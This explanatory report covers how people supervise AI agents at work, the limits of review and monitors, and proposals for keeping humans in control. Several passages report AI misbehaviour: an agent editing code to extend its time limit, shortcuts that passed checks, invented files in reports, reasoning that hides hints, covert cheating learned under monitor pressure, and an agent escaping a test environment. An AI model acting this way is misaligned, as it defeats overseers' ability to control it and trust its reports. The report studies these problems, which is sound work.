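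When mathematicians digest a proof, they find simpler arguments, connect the result with others and work out where else the method applies. Many applications become possible only after that. AI systems benefit too, because they learned from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying. Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining and reviewing proofs. He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear expert talk about it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even when a computer has verified it. By that standard the Riemann proof was incomplete in November. Alpöge has said he will do his best to understand and explain it.

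AI systems can help readers digest proofs, as Rubinstein's guide shows, but Tao warns that their writing can be too smooth. Human authors tend to slow down or apologize at the difficult points, so readers know where to concentrate. An AI-written account may make the hardest step look as easy as the routine ones. This especially hurts readers with limited working memory, who need to know which steps need the most attention.

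### Claims without a short statement

Certifying the Riemann proof was possible because people could state exactly what they wanted in one line. Some other tasks can also be stated exactly. For example, a program that sorts a list should return the same items in increasing order, and a proof checker can confirm that it always does. But the statement still needs care, because if it leaves out "the same items", a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

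Nobody can write such a statement for whether a contract is fair or whether a cancer treatment is the best choice for a particular patient. Nobody can write a complete one for most software either. People can specify how a payroll program should round a payment, but not what would make it easy to use, so someone still has to review the program.

Part of the problem can be stated exactly for the hospital whose ward doors lock when the sprinklers cut the power. The designers could require that no ward door ever locks while the sprinklers are running, and a computer could check a formal model of the building against that rule. But somebody would first have to think of the rule and make sure that the model matched the real wiring. A list of everything that must never happen in a hospital might be longer than the 10,000 lines of the Hodge conjecture, and no program could identify what the designers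 had left out.

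## Field studies and figures on people supervising AI agents at work

Computers can't certify most work as they did the Riemann proof, so companies rely on people to supervise the agents that do it. The most detailed study of this supervision comes from researchers who spent time in a biology laboratory. The largest figures come from Anthropic, where agents write far more than engineers have time to read. People in both places check only a small part of what agents do, and some errors don't show up in that part.

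### Auditing, watching and steering in a laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks. The paper divides supervision into steering an agent beforehand, watching it live and auditing its work afterwards.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. If three flies move at 2, 10 and 6 millimetres per second, an agent that measures only the third gets the right average by luck. If the third fly moved at 9 instead, the agent would report 9 when the average was 7.

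The team caught the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps, because the output alone didn't reveal it. This took time and required someone who knew that the laboratory always calculates per fly first.

Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The agent had to turn positions into speeds, smooth them, apply a cutoff and discard the periods when the fly wasn't walking. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the data with a plot of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, because a walking fly alternates its legs. The plot showed a long table of coordinates as one pattern he could see at a glance.

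But the plot couldn't reveal every mistake. The programming language Python counts from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that passes frame numbers between them without converting them attaches every label to the wrong frame. The program runs without errors and the plot still looks reasonable. Passi and Singh present this as a case of live monitoring, but the team ran its agents and studied the results instead of watching the agents continuously. Someone watching live would have to spot the same error while the agent moved on to other things.

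The team argued about how detailed the instructions for steering the agent should be. Sparse instructions left the agent to guess the method, while detailed ones required the scientists to think through nearly every step themselves. The team's supervisor also worried that, in writing detailed instructions, the scientists might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions but used more tokens, which made it cost more.

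Giving an agent instructions and limits also doesn't ensure that it will follow them. When the AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, hit a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

People seem to supervise mostly at the steering stage. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. The scientists' plan was fine, but in carrying it out the agent decided to use one fly for the whole group.

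The fieldwork can't show how common such failures are, since it describes a few cases from one team. That team's job was to look for faults, so its members probably looked harder for them than most people do at work.

### More output than people can read

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the agents that staff ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research departments, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study's methods, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*.

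*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) also estimates, by department, how long it would take a person to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
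| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours. The engineers' figure is about 6.4 million words, or 8.5 million tokens, enough to fill a leading model's context window more than eight times. Much of this text may not be worth reading, but a person has to decide which parts are, and checking a passage usually takes longer than reading it.

Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person to reply. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An engineer compared the agents to children who want a juice box opened as urgently as they want help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein points out that the study did not examine whether idle agents matter to the business. An agent that waits an hour does little harm, while a person who hurries to keep it busy may approve something they shouldn't.

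Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as building tools to monitor agents. Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest in the infrastructure department, at 29%. An automatic classifier produced these figures from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. According to Park, the classifier also counted sessions spent writing reusable instructions for Claude or documenting ways of working, so the share for managing agents alone is below 22%. These figures are also shares of sessions, which may differ from shares of people's time.

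Other companies are probably less stretched. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time, and even those who ran several spent 80% of their time with one. Jellyfish suggests that people may reach the limit of their attention at about two agents, but also that some agents may need little attention. Runs also tend to be short. In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before handing control back, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Only about one run in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

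### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Engineers were producing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026). If an engineer spent four hours a week reviewing code in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much at the same pace would take 180 hours a week. Human review was already the bottleneck by the time of an earlier Anthropic report, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

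In 2025, Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, found a milder version of this in data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review. The average request was 154% larger, reviews took 91% longer, and there were 9% more bugs per developer. These are correlations, and teams that use AI heavily may differ from others in other ways.

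In the most careful comparison of quality, Wilmers and colleagues compared code that an agent had written for someone with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the software. People later deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. This is good evidence that agents don't fill a codebase with obvious rubbish, but much weaker evidence about subtle faults, because people delete bad code only once they notice it's bad. If reviewers are overwhelmed, faulty code may stay in place and count as good.

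Developers' habits make this more likely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These are sensible ways to save effort, but an agent's work can pass its test and still be wrong, as happened with the agent that measured one fly.

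Reviewing can also use up the time that AI saves. In a 2025 randomized trial by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may well have disappeared with newer ones. But the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

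### What the company's figures leave open

Lines of code are easy to count, but they don't measure how much useful work people did. According to The State of AI, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. That was half the increase in code per engineer that Anthropic reported at the time. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts even the lower figure and asks for better measurements.

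METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. According to Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. A 45-fold rise in code accompanied a rough doubling of the pace of development. The two figures use different starting dates and measure different things, but the gap suggests that much of the extra code contributes little or that something other than code limits the pace.

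Outsiders can't check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. Wilmers and colleagues published no raw data. They estimated how much agents raise output by comparing 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the engineers chose when to start. An engineer who started using agents at the beginning of a big project would have produced more code that month anyway.

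The figures also don't show how many of the agents' mistakes people missed. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how well people oversee agents' actions and says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems. They could thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved work and count the errors.

### Approval fatigue

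Many agents ask for permission before doing something risky, such as deleting a file. Mitchell and her co-authors warn of "approval fatigue", in which people who receive such requests all day stop paying attention to what they approve.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person to review an agent's actions more often can make the agent less safe. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions, one of them harmful. One safety program asks a person about the five actions that look riskiest. It has an 80% chance of including the harmful one, and the person, who is still fresh, has a 90% chance of noticing it if it's included, so the overall chance of catching it is 72%. Another program asks about all 300 actions, and the tired person has only a 30% chance of noticing the harmful one.

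Five requests: 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

All 300 requests: 1.0 × 0.3 = 30%

Asking about everything would be better only if the person's chance of noticing stayed above 72%. These numbers are invented, and the best number of requests depends on how quickly real people tire.

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to repeated prompts comes from medicine. In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that doctors and nurses became about 30% less likely to accept a computer's reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They were ignoring reminders, while people who supervise AI agents approve actions, but in both cases people stop considering each message separately.

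The evidence on agents is more ambiguous. Anthropic reported in 2026 that people approved 93% of Claude Code's requests. That could mean people weren't reading the requests, or that the ones they approved were harmless. Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which may be a better use of their attention.

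Some organizations no longer require human approval for AI actions. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software company JumpCloud in which the share of organizations requiring a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let AI take such actions with nobody involved rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud sells tools for controlling access to computer systems, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures.

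A decline in the quality of human review can be hard to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that reviewers may be overwhelmed long before a failure gets past them. Until then, the records look the same as they would if the reviews were careful, with a person approving every action.

### Loss of skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to the operators of factories and power plants when machines take over the routine work. Designers automate the easy parts and leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate. The operators then watch a system that seldom fails, though experiments had shown that people can't stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. They must also take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation,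 though they have had less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes a similar point about laws such as the EU's AI Act. These laws rely on competent human overseers, but people stay competent by practising work that AI now does for them.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer, gives this argument some support. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out these growths. Before the clinics had the system, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients. After the clinics introduced it, doctors found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The doctors were experienced, and the drop took only a few months. But the researchers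 compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

In a randomized experiment on learning published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to do programming tasks with a code library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill a supervisor needs most. The loss isn't inevitable, since people who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who let it do the work.

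Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings that showed weaker connections between brain areas in people who wrote essays with a language model. These recordings are poor evidence of lost skill, because the brain would probably be less active during any easier task, and lower activity during a task doesn't show that ability has declined.

Tired reviewers could also affect the AI systems. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that are harder to review properly. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

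They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is strongest for jobs where agents already do nearly everything. A doctor who still examines many patients without AI gets regular practice, but an engineer whose company has AI write over 90% of its code may get hardly any.

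### What workers say about checking

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people in 2025 who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 real tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort this took compared with working without AI. People who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Participants also said their work had shifted from gathering information and writing to checking what the AI had produced. The survey relied on participants' own accounts, so it can't show whether their checks worked.

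In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people about how AI was changing their work. Some engineers feared losing the deep technical knowledge they needed to supervise Claude.

The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains in *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why checking AI's work is so tiring. Someone writing a briefing usually knows when it is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point to stop. Checkers who find nothing have nothing to show for the effort, while those who find an error have to correct the text and check it again.

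Feigh notes from a review of 86 studies that people also remember what they wrote better than what they only read. An author who comes across a figure on page 40 may remember writing a different one on page 3. A person who only reviewed the document is less likely to remember the earlier figure, and so has a harder time catching errors that involve two distant passages.

### Reading agents' logs and reasoning

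Agents' detailed records can be very long even for a small task. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, according to Passi and Singh. Reading the messages takes half an hour at normal speed, and anyone with a list of presidents' birthplaces and a map could probably check the answer in less time.

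Agents' written reasoning doesn't always give the real reasons for what they did, so it is an unreliable shortcut for the people supervising them. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. Both models are old now, but two reviews from 2026 still advise against relying on such reasoning. Passi and Singh consider it a poor substitute for proper records. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can also hide failures in their final reports, for instance by making up a file they couldn't find.

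Companies increasingly use other models to read agents' records. At Anthropic, staff have built agents that sort requests from other agents by importance, and they have agents review each other's work. Employees then read one agent's report on another's work, and they can miss whatever the reviewing agent left out.

AI monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning, even though that reasoning is incomplete. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o look for cheating by a stronger model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

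Anthropic took the opposite approach when it introduced a monitor for Claude Code in 2026. The monitor doesn't read the agent's explanations when deciding whether to block an action, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The two approaches are compatible, because a supervisor has good reason to stop an agent that writes that it is about to cheat, but still has to check an action that the agent describes as safe.

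## Proposals for keeping people in charge

Better monitors can stop some of an agent's mistakes, but people still have to decide what agents may do and notice when agents go wrong. Researchers, lawmakers and AI companies disagree about how much people need to understand to do this. Some want supervisors to maintain a minimum level of knowledge, some want to limit how capable AI becomes, and some want to build AI that people can understand. Others would leave most of the checking, and perhaps some of the decisions, to AI.

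### Requiring a minimum of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want institutions to find out whether the people who approve AI recommendations would spot a bad one. A hospital, for example, can make a doctor sign off every recommendation without knowing this. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least that a person in a particular job must understand to supervise an AI system properly. They argue that a person below this threshold can still approve the system's output but mainly serves as someone to blame.

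The threshold covers three abilities. Verification is finding faults in an output that sounds right. Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning behind it, without AI and under time pressure, when something has gone wrong. Boundary awareness is knowing when to stop, for instance because important evidence is missing. In the fruit-fly task, verification would mean noticing that the agent had measured only one fly, and reconstruction would mean working out how it should have calculated the average. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Someone who scores 95 on verification, 95 on reconstruction and 20 on boundary awareness averages 70, but may still let the system carry on when it should stop.

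Lin and colleagues propose testing people without AI help, for example by planting bugs in code or errors in patients' records. They want these checks to be occasional and quick, which could make them unreliable. A hospital that wants to keep reviewers who catch 80% of errors and retrain those who catch only 50% might not be able to tell the two groups apart.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance of passing for a reviewer who catches 80% | Chance of passing for a reviewer who catches 50% |
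|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 88% | 17% |
| 30 | 20 | 97% | 5% |

With ten errors, about one weak reviewer in six would pass. Thirty errors would give a much clearer result but take five hours, at ten minutes each. The hospital would also have to add error-free records to catch reviewers who object to everything.

Nobody yet knows where the threshold lies for any job. Lin and colleagues say that supervision tends to collapse suddenly, because a supervisor's lost knowledge goes unnoticed until the AI fails. But a supervisor's knowledge could also decline steadily, with the loss discovered all at once. The threshold may also be higher than they intend. They say doctors need not be able to diagnose patients without AI, yet one of their tests has doctors list, unaided, the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which is a large part of diagnosis.

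To keep people's knowledge fresh, Lin and colleagues suggest prompting users to state their assumptions before they see the AI's answer. If this happened every time, people would soon type anything to get past the prompt, much as they rush through approval requests. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend prompting users only in unusual or high-stakes cases, and warn that the prompts won't work if employers reward only speed.

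Lin and colleagues' proposal assumes that a person can learn enough to supervise the task. Practice can restore a skill, but it probably won't let anyone grasp five interacting variables at once, which Halford's participants couldn't do. Lin and colleagues accept that some jobs will be beyond the people who hold them. In those cases they would redesign the work, shrink the person's role or move responsibility elsewhere, perhaps to a team. Team members can divide up the reading, but they don't share a working memory, so a team helps only when the problem can also be divided.

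Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or exam marking, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

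Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, but the law doesn't include a test like Lin's. Its oversight rules also don't cover most coding agents, because writing software is not on the high-risk list. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

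### Limiting how far AI may exceed people

If people can't learn fast enough, AI companies could hold their models back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Human abilities would have to grow mainly through better tools and education, since neither training nor implants has much improved working memory in healthy people.

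Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier as OpenAI's chief scientist. A tester gives the model a text it has not seen and notes the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

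If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor models. They did not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that didn't.

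An older proposal would limit computing power instead. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) called for hard caps on the computation that companies use to train and run AI, and argued that governments could enforce them because only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. A cap on running AI would also limit how fast it works, which a perplexity limit would not. But companies keep learning to do more with the same computing power. For that reason, a METR commentator quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

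Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures. He objected that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The scores below measure general capability and come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply, and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

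| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o's | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lowest of the four | 137 |

A loss limit could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already acknowledged that advances outside pretraining were a problem for his proposal. Kaplan added that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

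Kaplan also warned that companies could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose a company changed its model to give half of all probability to a token that never appears in real text. The probability of every real token would halve, so perplexity would double. The company could then delete the added token and recover its original model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give some real tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would easily catch either trick. But companies could also change how they divide text into tokens, or train on something other than predicting the next token, and it might be unclear whether that counted as cheating.

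Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit was in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without fully using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, AI could catch up very quickly. They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply, because it would slow development for a while and the companies could improve the rules over time.

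Even an honest perplexity score would not show how much a supervisor can follow. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. Yet people could still catch many of AI's mistakes at that time. Perplexity is also an average over a whole text, while a supervisor may face one argument that depends on five facts at once. Two models with the same score could explain that argument very differently.

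The length of the context window is no better a measure, because it doesn't determine how hard an answer is to check. Anyone may be able to check a quotation that a model found in a million tokens, while a treatment it recommends after reading a single page may be impossible to check for years. A more useful limit would depend on how many planted errors supervisors caught with their usual tools, and would tighten when they missed more. Kaplan's suggestions go some way towards this. Alongside loss, he would track models' capabilities once all their training is complete, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

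### Building AI that people can follow

If AI systems worked in ways that people could understand, supervisors would need less skill and companies might need fewer limits. Horvitz and West warned in *Science* in June 2026 that time to build such systems is running out.

Today's models write much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives supervisors a readable but incomplete record. In 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI organizations warned that this could change. Developers might train models to reason in vectors instead of words, or reward tidy-looking reasoning until it no longer reflects what a model is doing. The latter happened when OpenAI trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning. Either change would make later models harder to supervise, even if they made no more mistakes.

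Developers can reward clarity, but at some loss of accuracy. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to solve primary-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder to check, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging them. When the researchers also rewarded solutions that a much smaller model could check, people found them easier to judge, but the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when training rewarded correct answers alone. A company competing for customers may not want to give up that much accuracy.

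Looking inside a model is even harder. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps Claude took to produce its answers and found, for example, that it picked rhyming words before writing the line that led up to them. The researchers needed a few hours to understand what they saw, even for prompts of a few dozen words, and the method captured only part of the computation. AI can probably do much of this work now, but people would then depend on one AI system's account of another.

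Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but never combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. A program that only designs proteins fits this description, and people can test its proteins in a laboratory without understanding how it designed them. It would be much harder to get companies to give up general-purpose agents, which already write most of Anthropic's code.

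These proposals work only if important reasoning can be explained in terms people can understand. That is often possible, since people have turned centuries of difficult mathematics into theories that students can learn. But it can take years, and an AI system may be working on other problems by then. An explanation can also be simple because it omits the difficult part, like an account of the hospital's door locks that doesn't mention the sprinklers.

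### Letting people set the aims

People could concentrate on what they want AI to do instead of trying to follow the details. A couple having a house built can rely on a surveyor to check the builder's work, as long as the surveyor has the relevant knowledge and isn't working for the builder. Similarly, AI systems could check AI work through debates, monitoring or formal proofs, while people set the aims and limits.

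AI checkers may miss the same faults. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of faults. But if every model trained in a similar way missed the same 4%, adding more such models would never bring the share of missed faults below 4%. Using models from different companies might help, though they learn from much of the same text. People would also have to recheck a sample themselves to estimate how many faults all the checkers miss.

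People can also forget an aim. If the hospital's designers asked only for secure wards and working sprinklers, AI checkers could confirm both even if patients could not leave during a fire.

### Handing over decisions

Some people at AI companies expect AI to take over certain decisions as well as the checking. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that this view was common inside Anthropic. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees thought that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing its decisions will lead to deaths. They compare this to driving, which they think people should do less once self-driving cars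 are clearly safer.

Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February 2026 Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

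Critics of this view fear that people who hand over one decision after another will lose their freedom to choose. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote, without naming Anthropic, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that expecting a handover is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that not everyone who expects one thinks it would be good.

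Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks. He thought it clearly desirable in many cases for AI to drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program. He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs or to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

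Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. OpenAI can partly answer this, since it said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment. Amodei's post did not address his own earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). These companies compete for customers and investors, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

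Amodei's distinction is useful, but some decisions fall on both sides of it. An AI system that assigns hospital beds is carrying out a task, but it is also deciding who gets treated first. Distributing an economy's resources, as in his 2024 essay, looks much more like governing. Whether people can measure a decision's results may matter more than which side it falls on.

Driving is an unusually easy case. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. If self-driving cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of seeing no deaths in m miles would be

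e^(−1.2m / 100,000,000)

This falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, that would be good evidence that the cars were safer, even if nobody understood how their software worked. The evidence would apply only to similar software on similar roads, so a major update might require a new test.

No country can fight the same war or adopt the same constitution thousands of times to test whether AI decides better than people. In February Amodei said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. Even if he is right, nobody could gather a safety record for these weapons like the one for cars before the first war in which they mattered.

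People also need to be able to take back decisions they have handed to AI. A city that lets AI drive its buses can return to human drivers if crashes rise, as long as enough people still know how to drive a bus. After ten years of AI drawing up a country's budget, few officials might still be able to do it, and the people who had gained from the AI's choices would have good reason to keep it in charge.
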